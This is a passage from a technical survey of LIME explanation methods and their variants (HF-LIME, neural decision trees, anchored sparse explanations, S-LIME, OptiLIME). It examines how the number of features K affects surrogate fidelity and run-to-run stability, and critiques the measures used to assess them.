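|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.396 | 0.162 | 0.134 |
| Random forest | 0.299 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| Neural network | 0.569 | 0.253 | 0.241 |

The spline reduces LEMON's error by more than a third for random forests but only about 5% for neural networks. Shrestha and colleagues describe HF-LIME as having the lowest error across all settings, but their table includes exceptions. For example, for the neural network trained on breast cancer data, LEMON's error at the default width is 0.228 and HF-LIME's is 0.287.

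LIME's error in that same case is 0.985, which is higher than the largest possible error for a surrogate that always outputs 0.5. Much of this is probably due to the test samples, which Shrestha and colleagues drew with the sampler that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting. The dataset has 32 features, so the default kernel width is about 4.2. If the columns are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the test samples spread about four times as widely as the ones LIME fits. LIME's line then has to extrapolate far beyond its data, so the comparison with LEMON is more informative than the one with LIME.

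HF-LIME takes a maximum number of terms and a maximum number of features per term as inputs, so the user still has to choose the surrogate's size before fitting it. Shrestha and colleagues don't report the values they used, and they don't test the explanations on people. They state that MARS is about as interpretable as linear regression, which is plausible if the model has three hinge functions but not if it has thirty.

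They also reduce the spline to one contribution per feature by combining the coefficients of all the terms that use that feature. If they do this by adding the coefficients, the result can be badly wrong. For example, a straight line with slope 1 can appear in the spline as two hinges, max(0, x − t) with coefficient +1 and max(0, t − x) with coefficient −1. These coefficients add up to zero, even though the feature affects the spline's output at every value.

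### Trees with gradual splits

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) convert an ordinary decision tree into a small neural network. A tree with m leaves becomes a network with m − 1 units for the splits and m units for the leaves. Each hard threshold t becomes a smooth curve, tanh(γ(x − t)), where γ sets how sharp the split is. Further training adjusts the splits and leaf values to match the black box.

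They explained neural networks with four hidden layers, trained on eight tabular datasets. The table gives the R² of three surrogates and of GLIME, a linear variant that builds the kernel into the sampling:

| Dataset | Linear LIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree | GLIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
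| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The neural tree beats linear LIME on seven of the eight datasets, and on California Housing the difference is enormous. On Ames Housing, however, both trees do worse than the plain linear surrogate, perhaps because house prices there are close to a sum of separate effects. GLIME beats the neural tree on Breast Cancer and Ames Housing. Without California Housing, the averages are 0.72 for the neural tree and 0.69 for GLIME, so better sampling with a linear surrogate gets most of the way. (If Bouyahia and Kalogeratos scored each method on its own samples, GLIME may also have had an easier neighbourhood to fit.)

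Another experiment added hidden layers to the black box. Linear LIME's R² fell fastest, often to below 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers. The ordinary tree levelled off or declined, while the neural tree scored well above both. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos conclude that linear models are fundamentally unable to approximate deep networks. That claim is too strong, because in their main experiment the networks had four hidden layers, yet linear LIME never scored below 0.24 and twice exceeded 0.86. A linear surrogate's fit must depend on more than the number of layers.

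Their theory gives some idea of what extra fidelity costs. They offer rough bounds, which they call indicative, for a smooth black box. A linear surrogate's minimum error shrinks with the square of the neighbourhood's radius, so the only way to reduce it is to explain a smaller region. A tree can reduce its error by growing, in proportion to

$$2^{-\text{depth}/m} \text{ for an ordinary tree}, \qquad 2^{-2\,\text{depth}/m} \text{ for a neural tree}$$

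where m is the effective number of dimensions near the input. With m = 5, halving the error takes five more levels of an ordinary tree, or up to 32 times as many leaves. A neural tree would need about six times as many.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos don't report the depth or number of leaves of their trees, and they didn't test the trees on people. They argue that a reader can still extract a rule by following a path from the root to a leaf. But their experiments set γ to 1, which makes the splits very gradual. If a feature scaled between 0 and 1 has a value of 0.6, a hard split at 0.5 outputs 1, while this soft split outputs about 0.1 before further training. Many leaves can therefore contribute to the prediction, and a single path omits most of them.

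The explanation can instead be a list of feature weights. In their analysis, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define these weights as the neural tree's gradient at the explained input. The list is as easy to read as LIME's, but it describes only a linear approximation to the neural tree. The R² of 0.96 on California Housing is for the whole neural tree, so a user who sees only the list can't assume that the list fits the black box equally well.

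## How can one tell whether the surrogate reflects the black box?

Researchers measure a surrogate's fidelity mainly by its local R² on the samples LIME used for the fit, its error on fresh samples, its recovery of features known to matter, and its agreement with the black box at the explained input. A surrogate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Local R² and what an average hides

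LIME already has all the numbers needed to compute local R². Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the fitting samples and showing the estimate to the user. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, treats an R² close to 0 as a sign that the explanation is unreliable. This rule is sensible because a surrogate that reproduces almost none of the black box's variation reveals little about it. A high R² is weaker evidence that an explanation is reliable because, as the earlier examples showed, it can come from a very small neighbourhood or from words that LIME tends to delete together.

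Applied studies often reduce local R² to one number for a whole dataset. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) explain neural networks that detect power line faults and predict buildings' energy use. They define LIME's fidelity as the mean local R² over all test cases.

A mean like this can hide a group of inputs that LIME explains badly. In the building data, 94% of the records are residential or commercial and about 6% are educational or institutional. If local R² were 0.9 for every building in the larger group and 0.1 for every building in the smaller one, the mean would still be 0.85, which would badly mislead a school about its own explanation. Reporting the lowest values, or printing local R² beside each explanation, would reveal the problem.

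Readers of the same study could easily confuse two measures called fidelity. Nanduri and colleagues report fidelity scores of 1.00 for fault detection and 0.998 for energy use, but both are for SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. For LIME they give no number and say only that it works well for faults and poorly for energy use. Their SHAP scores measure whether the feature contributions, added to a baseline, equal the black box's output. SHAP constructs its contributions to add up this way, so a score near 1 mostly confirms that the calculation worked.

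### Error on fresh samples

Measuring the surrogate's error on new samples from the same neighbourhood shows whether it has overfitted the samples it was fitted to. With LIME's usual settings, the error on new samples is close to the error on the original ones. In the experiments on 16 datasets described earlier, Koriche and colleagues tested LIME and two methods of their own, and the average error on the new samples never differed from the error on the fitting samples by more than 0.005, on a scale where a wrong class label counts as 1.

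Checking the surrogate on fresh samples matters more when there are few samples per coefficient. With 100 equally weighted samples and five features, the error on fresh samples would be about an eighth higher than on the samples used for the fit, and higher still because LIME also used those samples to choose the five features. A narrow kernel has a similar effect because it leaves few samples with much weight.

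Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that R² can be negative, which means that the surrogate predicts worse than a constant. This can't happen on the fitting samples if the surrogate is a least-squares fit with a constant term, because such a fit is at least as good as predicting the average output every time. A negative value therefore means that the surrogate was evaluated on samples unlike those it was fitted to, or that its weights don't come from least squares.

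Unlike fresh samples from the same neighbourhood, samples from a different one can show that the surrogate was fitted to the wrong neighbourhood. But they test the surrogate in a region it wasn't fitted to, as in the HF-LIME comparison.

### Features known to matter

Another approach is to explain a model whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one for books and one for DVDs. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify the reviews as positive or negative, limiting both to at most 10 features per review. They explained every prediction on the 400 test reviews in each set, with K = 10 and 15,000 perturbed samples, and measured recall, the share of the features used by the classifier that appeared in the explanation.

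LIME's average recall was above 90% for both the logistic regressions and the decision trees on both datasets. One alternative, a greedy method that repeatedly removes the word contributing most to the predicted class, did much worse on the trees than on the logistic regressions, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

This was good evidence that LIME could find the relevant words among many irrelevant ones. A random choice of ten words from a review with 100 distinct words would recover only 10% of the relevant ones on average. But K was at least as large as the number of relevant words, which made the test easier because LIME never had to leave one out.

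An explanation with fewer features than the classifier uses should contain the most important ones, but recall doesn't measure whether it does. If the classifier uses ten words and K is 3, recall is at most 30%, and it reaches 30% with any three of those words, whether they are the strongest or the weakest.

Recall also doesn't penalize an explanation for including irrelevant features. If a tree uses only four words for a review, an explanation that lists those four and six irrelevant ones has a recall of 100%. The irrelevant words may have weights near zero, which would warn a careful reader, but recall doesn't take weights into account, so it would be 100% even if all the signs were reversed.

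The result also applies only to the kind of model tested. In the later test by Gaudel and colleagues, LIME found only about half of the features that a logistic regression used. Nobody has a list of the right features for a large neural network, so LIME's choices can't be checked against one.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a second simulation that used the weights and didn't require a known list. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them changed the black box's predicted class. A simulated user then removed any of these features that appeared in the explanation and checked whether the surrogate's predicted class changed. The results from LIME matched those from the black box better than the results from three alternatives did, for four kinds of classifier on both datasets. This test is closer to how a person would use an explanation, but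 it detects only errors large enough to change the class.

Some studies remove the highest-ranked features and record how the black box's prediction changes. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) calls the resulting score fidelity. For a neural network explained with LIME, the score fell from 0.984 with three features removed to 0.734 with 82 removed. For XGBoost, a model made of many small trees, it stayed at about 0.62 with both LIME and SHAP. A score that barely changes whether 3 or 82 features are removed is little help in judging whether the ranking is right. A fidelity score of 0.62 also has no simple relation to a local R² of 0.62.

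### Agreement at the explained input

People read an explanation to learn about one prediction, so an obvious check is whether the surrogate reproduces that prediction. The anchoring gap, |g(x) − f(x)|, is the distance between the surrogate's output and the black box's output at the explained input. In the earlier three-feature example, it shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05 as K rises from 1 to 3. A LIME user can calculate it without any new queries because every component is on in the explained input, which makes g(x) the constant plus all the weights.

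A surrogate can fit its neighbourhood closely and still differ widely from the black box at the explained input, because least squares minimises the total weighted error over thousands of samples. The explained input has the highest proximity weight, but the other samples together easily outweigh it.

For example, suppose an image has ten patches. The black box's output rises by 0.05 with each visible patch, except that it jumps to 1.0, instead of reaching 0.5, when all ten are visible. The fit uses each of the 1,024 on/off combinations once, with equal weight. The table compares three surrogates:

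| | Five patches | All ten patches | All ten patches, forced to match f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.48 | 0.96 | −2.3 |
| Output for the intact image (black box: 1.0) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Predicted fall when one patch is hidden (black box: 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Recall of the ten patches | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary ten-patch surrogate has an excellent R² and perfect recall, but its output for the intact image is about half what it should be. It also greatly understates the effect of hiding a patch, because it does not capture the jump. Of the usual measures, only the anchoring gap, at 0.49, shows this.

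Forcing the surrogate to match the prediction makes it fit the other images worse than a constant would, and it still understates the effect of hiding a patch. The example is extreme, but it shows that matching the neighbourhood can conflict with matching the prediction.

### Explanations that must match the prediction

Koriche and colleagues built a method around this second goal, in an extended version of a paper that won an award at the UAI conference in 2025. Their explanations are linear, like LIME's, and have to meet two conditions. They can have at most k non-zero weights, and their output at the explained input must equal the black box's exactly, which the researchers call anchoring. (Unlike LIME's K, their k includes the constant.)

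One of their examples is a customer whose predicted loan rate is 8%. Her low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and her short credit history +11. Because the surrogate is anchored, the contributions add up to the rate she was offered.

They judge an explanation by its relevance error. Suppose a lender approves an applicant, and the explanation mentions only that her income is above 65,000 and her debt ratio below 30%. If the lender's model would refuse 2% of the applicants who match her on both points, the relevance error is 0.02. In general,

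$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(f(z) - f(x)\bigr)^2 \;\middle|\; w \cdot z = w \cdot x\right]$$

where w is the list of weights and w · z is the surrogate's output for z. Components take the values +1 and −1 here instead of 1 and 0, and the black box's outputs lie between −1 and 1. The condition after the bar selects the inputs that the explanation cannot tell apart from x. For a classifier with labels −1 and +1, the factor of ¼ makes each different label cost exactly 1.

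Minimising relevance error directly is impractical. A program would have to search through the possible sets of features and, for each one, average the black box's output over an enormous number of inputs. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the problem belongs among those that no known algorithm can solve exactly at scale. They minimise the fidelity error instead, which is the ordinary average error over the neighbourhood:

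$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(w \cdot z - f(z)\bigr)^2\right]$$

Anchoring connects the two errors. The argument has three steps:

1. Take the inputs that the explanation can't tell apart from x. The surrogate has the same output for all of them, and anchoring makes that output f(x). Its error on each one is therefore the difference between f(z) and f(x), so its average error on this group is the relevance error.
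2. The group contributes its average error, multiplied by its probability, to the fidelity error. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by the group's probability.
3. The group includes every input that agrees with x on the chosen features. Each component keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), so at most k components all keep theirs with probability at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k.

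Together these steps give

$$R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \, F(w)$$

In this formula σ measures concentration, so a larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood, the opposite of LIME's kernel width. With k = 5, the factor is 32 when σ is 0, about 4.8 when σ is 1 and 1.3 when σ is 3. The bound guarantees a fairly low relevance error when the fidelity error is low, but an explanation with a low relevance error may fit the rest of the neighbourhood badly.

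Without anchoring, the first step fails. In the ten-patch example, the five-patch surrogate has a mean squared error of 0.0035. But across images in which those five patches are visible, the mean squared difference between the black box's output and f(x) is 0.39, because most of these images lack the jump. That is about 110 times the surrogate's error, whereas the ratio could be at most 32 for an anchored surrogate with five features.

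### Two ways to compute them

Koriche and colleagues use an exact method, mixed-integer programming, that gives each feature an on/off switch. A weight can be non-zero only if its switch is on, at most k switches can be on, and weights must lie between −1 and 1. The solver stops when it proves that no permitted explanation fits the samples better, or after 120 seconds. It completed this proof for every input from datasets with up to 69 binary features, but for only 2 of 60 inputs from datasets with 149 or more.

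Their faster method is iterative hard thresholding. It starts with a constant equal to f(x) and no features. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, replaces the result with the nearest explanation that meets both conditions, and repeats these two steps 5,000 times. This took less than 0.15 seconds on a graphics processor at every size tested.

The fast method's fidelity errors matched the exact solver's to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets and were at most 6% higher on the others. Its theoretical guarantee is much weaker. At k = 5 and σ = 1, it allows a fidelity error roughly 500 times the best possible one, so the evidence for using the method comes from the experiments.

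### How LIME compared

The main comparison covered 160 inputs from the 16 datasets, with k = 5 and σ = 1. LIME always returned exactly five non-zero weights, but its surrogate never matched the black box at the explained input. The average gap between them ranged from 0.026 on Medical Charges to 0.783 on Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the gap exceeded 1. Because the labels are −1 and +1, a gap that large means the surrogate's output is on the wrong side of zero, and so implies the wrong class, unless the surrogate has greatly overshot the label. Koriche and colleagues describe a gap above 1 as more than the distance between the two classes, but the labels are 2 apart.

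The table gives average errors on fresh samples for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Compas | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Medical Charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
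| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, as one would expect, since it doesn't have to meet the anchoring condition. LIME's weights stayed within the size limit, so when the exact solver has proved its answer optimal, any five-weight LIME explanation with a lower error must break the anchoring condition. Across the 160 tasks, LIME's relative advantage in fidelity was closely correlated with its anchoring gap (r = 0.92). LIME still had the higher error on 56 of the tasks, presumably because its search for features is only approximate.

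The ranking reverses for relevance error. LIME was worse than the exact solver on 15 datasets and tied on Medical Charges, where both errors were tiny. Its error was typically about 1.3 times as high as the exact solver's, but six times as high on Credit Approval. The difference on any one dataset is uncertain because each had only ten inputs and the errors varied widely, but the consistent direction across 15 datasets is more convincing.

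On Cancer Drug Response, LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error, above the factor of 4.8 in the bound. The ratio never exceeded 1.95 for the anchored methods.

### What relevance error does and doesn't measure

Koriche and colleagues set relevance as the objective for their own framework. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't design LIME to minimise it or to match f(x) exactly, and the comparison used LIME's default settings, so the result doesn't show that LIME fails at what it was designed to do. LIME usually did better than the anchored methods on average error over the neighbourhood, which is much closer to what it minimises.

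The comparison isn't circular, however, because the anchored methods don't minimise relevance error either. They minimise fidelity error under an extra condition, and this lowers relevance error.

Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's higher relevance error to its failure to match the prediction, but that can't be the whole explanation. Changing the surrogate's constant would close the gap without changing the relevance error, because every output would shift by the same amount and the same inputs would still have the same output as x. The weights hardly matter either. Two different settings of five features rarely add up to exactly the same total, so the inputs that have the same output as x are usually those that match it on all five. Relevance error therefore tests which features the explanation contains.

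Anchoring, which forces the surrogate through f(x), must therefore help by changing which features end up in the surrogate. It raises the error most for sets of features whose best unanchored fit is far from f(x), so the anchored methods favour sets whose fit is already close.

LIME's own gap is therefore also a useful warning of relevance error. Suppose a classifier gives the explained input the label +1, and gives −1 to a share p of the inputs that match it on the chosen features. The average label among the matching inputs is 1 − 2p. LIME's output at the explained input roughly estimates this average, so the gap is about 2p, twice the relevance error p. On Nomao, halving the gap of 0.783 gives an estimated relevance error of about 0.39, close to the measured 0.405.

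A small gap between the surrogate and the black box at the explained input x is evidence of a good explanation only if the method didn't enforce it. Anchoring sets this gap to zero, so the gap can't reveal a poor anchored explanation. On Nomao, the exact solver's explanations match every prediction, yet more than a fifth of the inputs they don't distinguish from x get the other label.

### Raising k from 1 to 8

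Koriche and colleagues repeated the comparison at every k from 1 to 8 on Adult, Compas, California Housing and Student Performance. For both anchored methods, relevance error fell with each added weight on all four datasets. The bound loosens as k grows, from a factor of 1.4 at k = 1 to about 12 at k = 8, but the better fit outweighed this.

LIME's relevance error was higher than the anchored methods' at every explanation length k. It was about 1.3 times as high on California Housing and Student Performance, and 1.5 times as high on Adult. On Compas, LIME's error didn't fall steadily as k increased, and at k = 8 it was roughly four times the exact solver's. On all four datasets, the anchored methods had lower relevance errors with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. A LIME user therefore can't assume that a longer explanation or more samples will fix a poor choice of features.

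The curves can fall even if the weights don't become more accurate, because each added feature narrows the group of inputs that match x on the explanation's features. Once the explanation includes every feature, that group usually contains only x, and the relevance error is zero even if the weights are nonsense. Checking the weights still requires local R², or a direct test in which the user switches a feature off and queries the black box again.

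## Does the size of the surrogate affect whether the same explanation comes out twice?

LIME can return different explanations for the same input because each run draws new perturbed samples. The number of features, K, affects how much the list of features varies because it sets the cutoff in the ranking. The list changes from run to run if the last feature included and the first one left out are almost equally strong, but not if there is a wide gap between them.

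In *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used a black box that computes f = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, where the three features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. They ran the Lasso many times, each time on 1,000 new samples. It always selected x₁ first, but it selected x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of the runs.

Independent features correlate slightly by chance in any one set of samples. When x₂ is about to enter, the surrogate's remaining error still contains much of the effect of x₁. If x₃ happens to correlate with x₁ in that run, the Lasso attributes part of that effect to x₃. The covariances that the Lasso compares average 0.75 for x₂ and 0.70 for x₃, but their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.06 across runs, so x₃ sometimes enters first.

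| K | Usual list | Share of runs with that list | R² of that list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | about 100% | 0.49 |
| 2 | x₁, x₂ | about 80% | 0.76 |
| 3 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 100% | 1.00 |

Only K = 2 includes one of the two features with nearly equal weights and leaves out the other, so both a shorter and a longer list are more stable. K = 3 would remain stable if the black box had a fourth feature with a weight of 0.1, because the third feature's weight of 0.7 is much larger.

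The swap reduces fidelity only slightly, since x₁ and x₃ together have an R² of 0.73. But it looks large to a reader, because one run gives x₂ a weight of 0.75 and leaves out x₃, while another gives x₃ a weight of 0.7 and leaves out x₂. Without the cap, both runs would give the same three weights.

The Python package's largest-weights rule first fits a regression on all the features. That regression would recover all three weights here almost exactly, so the swap would disappear. With most black boxes, a linear surrogate leaves some error, and chance correlations between the features and that error shift the weights. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and two image patches have true weights of 0.050 and 0.046. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, the order of the two patches would reverse in about 16% of runs.

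### When a longer list is more stable

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, give a condition for a stable list. Let μ be a feature's average weight over many runs and σ² the variance of that weight. Feature i outranks a weaker feature j with probability at least 1 − ε if their weights vary independently and

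$$\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 \le \varepsilon\,(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2$$

The same K features appear in every run only if each of them always outranks every omitted feature. The chance of a different list is at most the sum of ε over all pairs of one selected and one omitted feature, and the pairs closest to the cutoff usually contribute most.

Longer lists are often less stable, because small weights tend to lie close together. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, explained a credit-scoring model with 100 variables and found that many had low, nearly equal weights. Choosing among such features is close to arbitrary. If 20 words were all equally important, two five-word lists would share only a quarter of their words on average, and more samples wouldn't help. Two 19-word lists would share about 95%, but only because each leaves out a single word.

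A longer list can also be more stable on real data. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 rows from four tabular datasets, with a random forest as the black box. They estimated how each feature's weight was distributed over the runs. A top-K list passed their test if every feature in it was clearly separated from every feature outside it. If the weights are normally distributed with equal variance, their threshold means that two separated features swap order in at most about 3% of runs. On Churn, a dataset of customers who may leave a company, about 30% of the rows passed at K = 4 and about 60% at K = 6. On Mobile, a dataset of phone prices, few passed at any K.

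Letting K vary between runs adds another source of instability. Conti, Daka and colleagues used the smallest number of features that accounted for 80% of the total absolute weight. If three features have average shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first two reach exactly 80%, so a tiny change between runs can move the list from two features to three. A fixed K of 2 would avoid this. On the same four datasets, with the adaptive rule, every LIME run gave the same set of features for 5 of 50 rows on Diabetes, 11 on Heart Disease, 5 on Churn and none on Mobile. For SHAP, the counts were between 25 and 50.

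### Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME

Zhou, Hooker and Wang address this instability with S-LIME, which keeps drawing samples until the choice of each feature is stable. It is a different method from Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME, which changes the distance from the input at which LIME draws samples.

S-LIME follows the Lasso path and runs a test before each new feature enters. For the two leading candidates, it computes ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, the average product of the feature and the surrogate's remaining error. The leader enters if

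$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of samples, and s² is the variance, across samples, of the difference between the two products. Z_α sets the required confidence and is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The 2 accounts for the sampling noise that a repeat run would add. If the leading candidate passes, a repeat run should put it ahead again with a probability of at least about 95%.

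If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs:

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z}\right)^2, \qquad Z = \frac{\hat c_1 - \hat c_2}{\sqrt{2s^2/n}}$$

The procedure then draws more samples and restarts the selection. In the three-feature example, a lead must exceed about 0.13 to pass with 1,000 samples, but the actual lead is 0.05. Around 7,000 samples would be enough, and x₃ would then enter first in only about 1% of runs. Halving the lead would quadruple the number of samples needed. The user sets a maximum number of samples because the procedure would run forever if two features were exactly equal.

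Zhou and colleagues ran each method 20 times per input and compared every pair of runs. Their score is the Jaccard index, the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average score for LIME, then for S-LIME:

| List length | Breast cancer, one case | Breast cancer, mean of 50 cases | Test function | Sepsis, one patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
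| 1 | 0.61 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.37 → 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.96 | 0.82 → 1.00 | 0.29 → 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 1.00 | 0.25 → 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 1.00 |

The breast cancer data have 30 features, and the black box is a random forest with 500 trees. In the one case examined, either of two features can rank first, so the one-feature list can change between runs, while the two-feature list is stable.

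The test function has five inputs, whose slopes at the explained point are about 18, 11.3, 10.9, 5.2 and 5. LIME's score drops for explanations with two or four features, the two lengths at which the cutoff falls between similar slopes (11.3 and 10.9, then 5.2 and 5).

The sepsis model is a recurrent neural network that reads 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, so LIME selects from 600 features. Repeated runs of LIME for this patient produce lists that share few features, however long the lists are.

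The Jaccard index makes long lists look more stable than they are. Swapping one feature lowers the score to 0 for a one-feature list but only to 0.67 for a five-feature list. In the average over 50 breast cancer cases, a score of 0.90 for one-feature lists means that 10% of the pairs disagreed. If each disagreeing pair of five-feature lists differed by only one feature, a score of 0.80 would mean that 60% of the pairs disagreed.

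S-LIME's advantage comes at least partly from extra samples. LIME used 1,000 per run, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000, or 100,000 for sepsis. A fairer comparison would give LIME the same number. S-LIME does add a way to find out how many samples a particular input needs. But it can draw more than necessary, because it tests the order in which features enter. With K = 3 in the earlier example, it would still draw thousands of samples to decide whether x₂ or x₃ enters first, although both end up in the list.

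### Separate indices for features and weights

Visani and colleagues measure stability by running LIME m times with the same settings. Their Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of features that two runs have in common:

$$\text{VSI} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{a<b} \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{K}$$

where F_a is the set of features that run a selects. They multiply the result by 100. Suppose K is 7 and two of ten runs replace the same feature with the same alternative. More than a third of the pairs then disagree, but the VSI is still 95. A score also has to be read against chance: random lists of seven features out of 20 would score 35.

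The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. For each run that selects a feature, Visani and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for its weight w:

$$w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$$

The CSI is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features and multiplied by 100. Runs that leave a feature out don't count towards that feature's score, so the CSI can be high even when the selected features keep changing between runs.

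The CSI is also lenient when LIME uses few samples, because the intervals are then wide. Weights of 0.25 and 0.40 count as equal if each interval extends 0.12 either way. If the variance formula is right, the intervals from two runs with the same expected weight overlap about 99% of the time, however noisy the runs are. The formula fails when the kernel is narrow. If the kernel gives much weight to only one sample in 20, the intervals are about 4.5 times too short, and fewer than half of the pairs would overlap. A low CSI is therefore a useful warning, but the weights may not be close even when the CSI is high.

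Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a gradient boosting model for loan applications in Italy, using 20 variables and ten runs. One choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations, while another gave a different surrogate each time. K was 7 in both cases, so the instability came from the other settings.

Several recent studies use measures that can miss features swapping in and out of the top K. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compares the ranking of all image regions, without cutting it off at K. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports high agreement for LIME over ten runs on each of 100 images (0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1), but that score covers only the ten patches with the largest average weights over the runs. It therefore measures how the order of those patches changes, not whether each run would have selected them.

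Distances between complete lists of weights can hide swaps too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares pairs of runs with a randomized baseline. Almost no pairs differed by more than the baseline when compared by the distance between their weights, but 24% to 49% did, depending on the dataset, when compared by the overlap of their top three features.

### Trading fit for stability with the kernel width

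In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani keep LIME's sampling and tune the kernel width. A wider kernel usually lowers R², but it makes the weights more stable because more samples count in the fit. OptiLIME therefore looks for the widest kernel that still reaches an R² chosen by the user. For a target T, it maximises

$$l(\sigma) = \begin{cases} R^2(\sigma) & \text{if } R^2(\sigma) \le T \\ 2T - R^2(\sigma) & \text{if } R^2(\sigma) > T \end{cases}$$

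The score is highest when R² equals the target. With a target of 0.9, a width with an R² of 0.95 and a width with an R² of 0.85 both score 0.85.

They tested the idea on a wavy curve with one input. As the kernel widened, R² fell and the CSI rose, and the search found a width of about 0.3 for a target R² of 0.9. They then used the same target to explain individual predictions from a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 medical features. The explanation for a 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel than the one for a 65-year-old, and both stability indices were low for the younger person. The searches took 147 and 123 seconds on a laptop.

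The method relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens. In the earlier exclusive-or example, R² falls to zero and then rises to 0.40, so a low R² target could lead to a very wide kernel that has little to do with the input being explained.

A smaller K generally lowers R² at every kernel width, so OptiLIME has to use a narrower kernel to reach the same target R², which makes the weights less stable. Sometimes no width reaches the target. For example, if a linear black box has ten equally important, independent features and K is 5, R² stays near 0.5 however narrow the kernel is.

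### Stable and wrong

More samples bring LIME's weights closer to fixed values. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for images, and *GLIME* (2023) contains a similar theorem. These guarantees are too cautious for choosing the number of samples in practice. For an image with 20 patches, Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee contains a factor of 20⁷, more than a billion. Conti, Daka and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 5,000 on the Diabetes data. With more samples, it became much rarer for a row to have no run that matched the feature set based on average weights, but only slightly more rows matched it in every run.

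The fixed values can be misleading. In the exclusive-or example, the weights at the default kernel width have the wrong sign, and a user who draws a million samples will get the wrong sign every time. The all-zero explanations that a very narrow kernel can produce are also stable. Conti, Parafita and Brando point out that a method can get the highest stability score with arbitrary weights, as long as they are distinct and never change. Visani and colleagues give the same warning about their own indices. Fixing the random seed makes LIME's output identical from run to run, but it only hides the sampling noise.

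The error from a small K is often much larger than the error from sampling. In the three-feature example with K = 1, the surrogate leaves 51% of the variance unexplained. With 1,000 samples, noise in its weight and constant increases that error by only about 0.2%, and unlimited samples would remove only that increase. Reducing the 51% requires a larger K, and K = 3 removes it entirely with a feature list that is just as repeatable.

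## How should K be chosen?

K has to suit both the person reading the explanation and the black-box model it describes. Experiments with people offer some guidance on how much information a reader can use, but none of the experiments below varied the number of features in a LIME explanation.

### What readers can use

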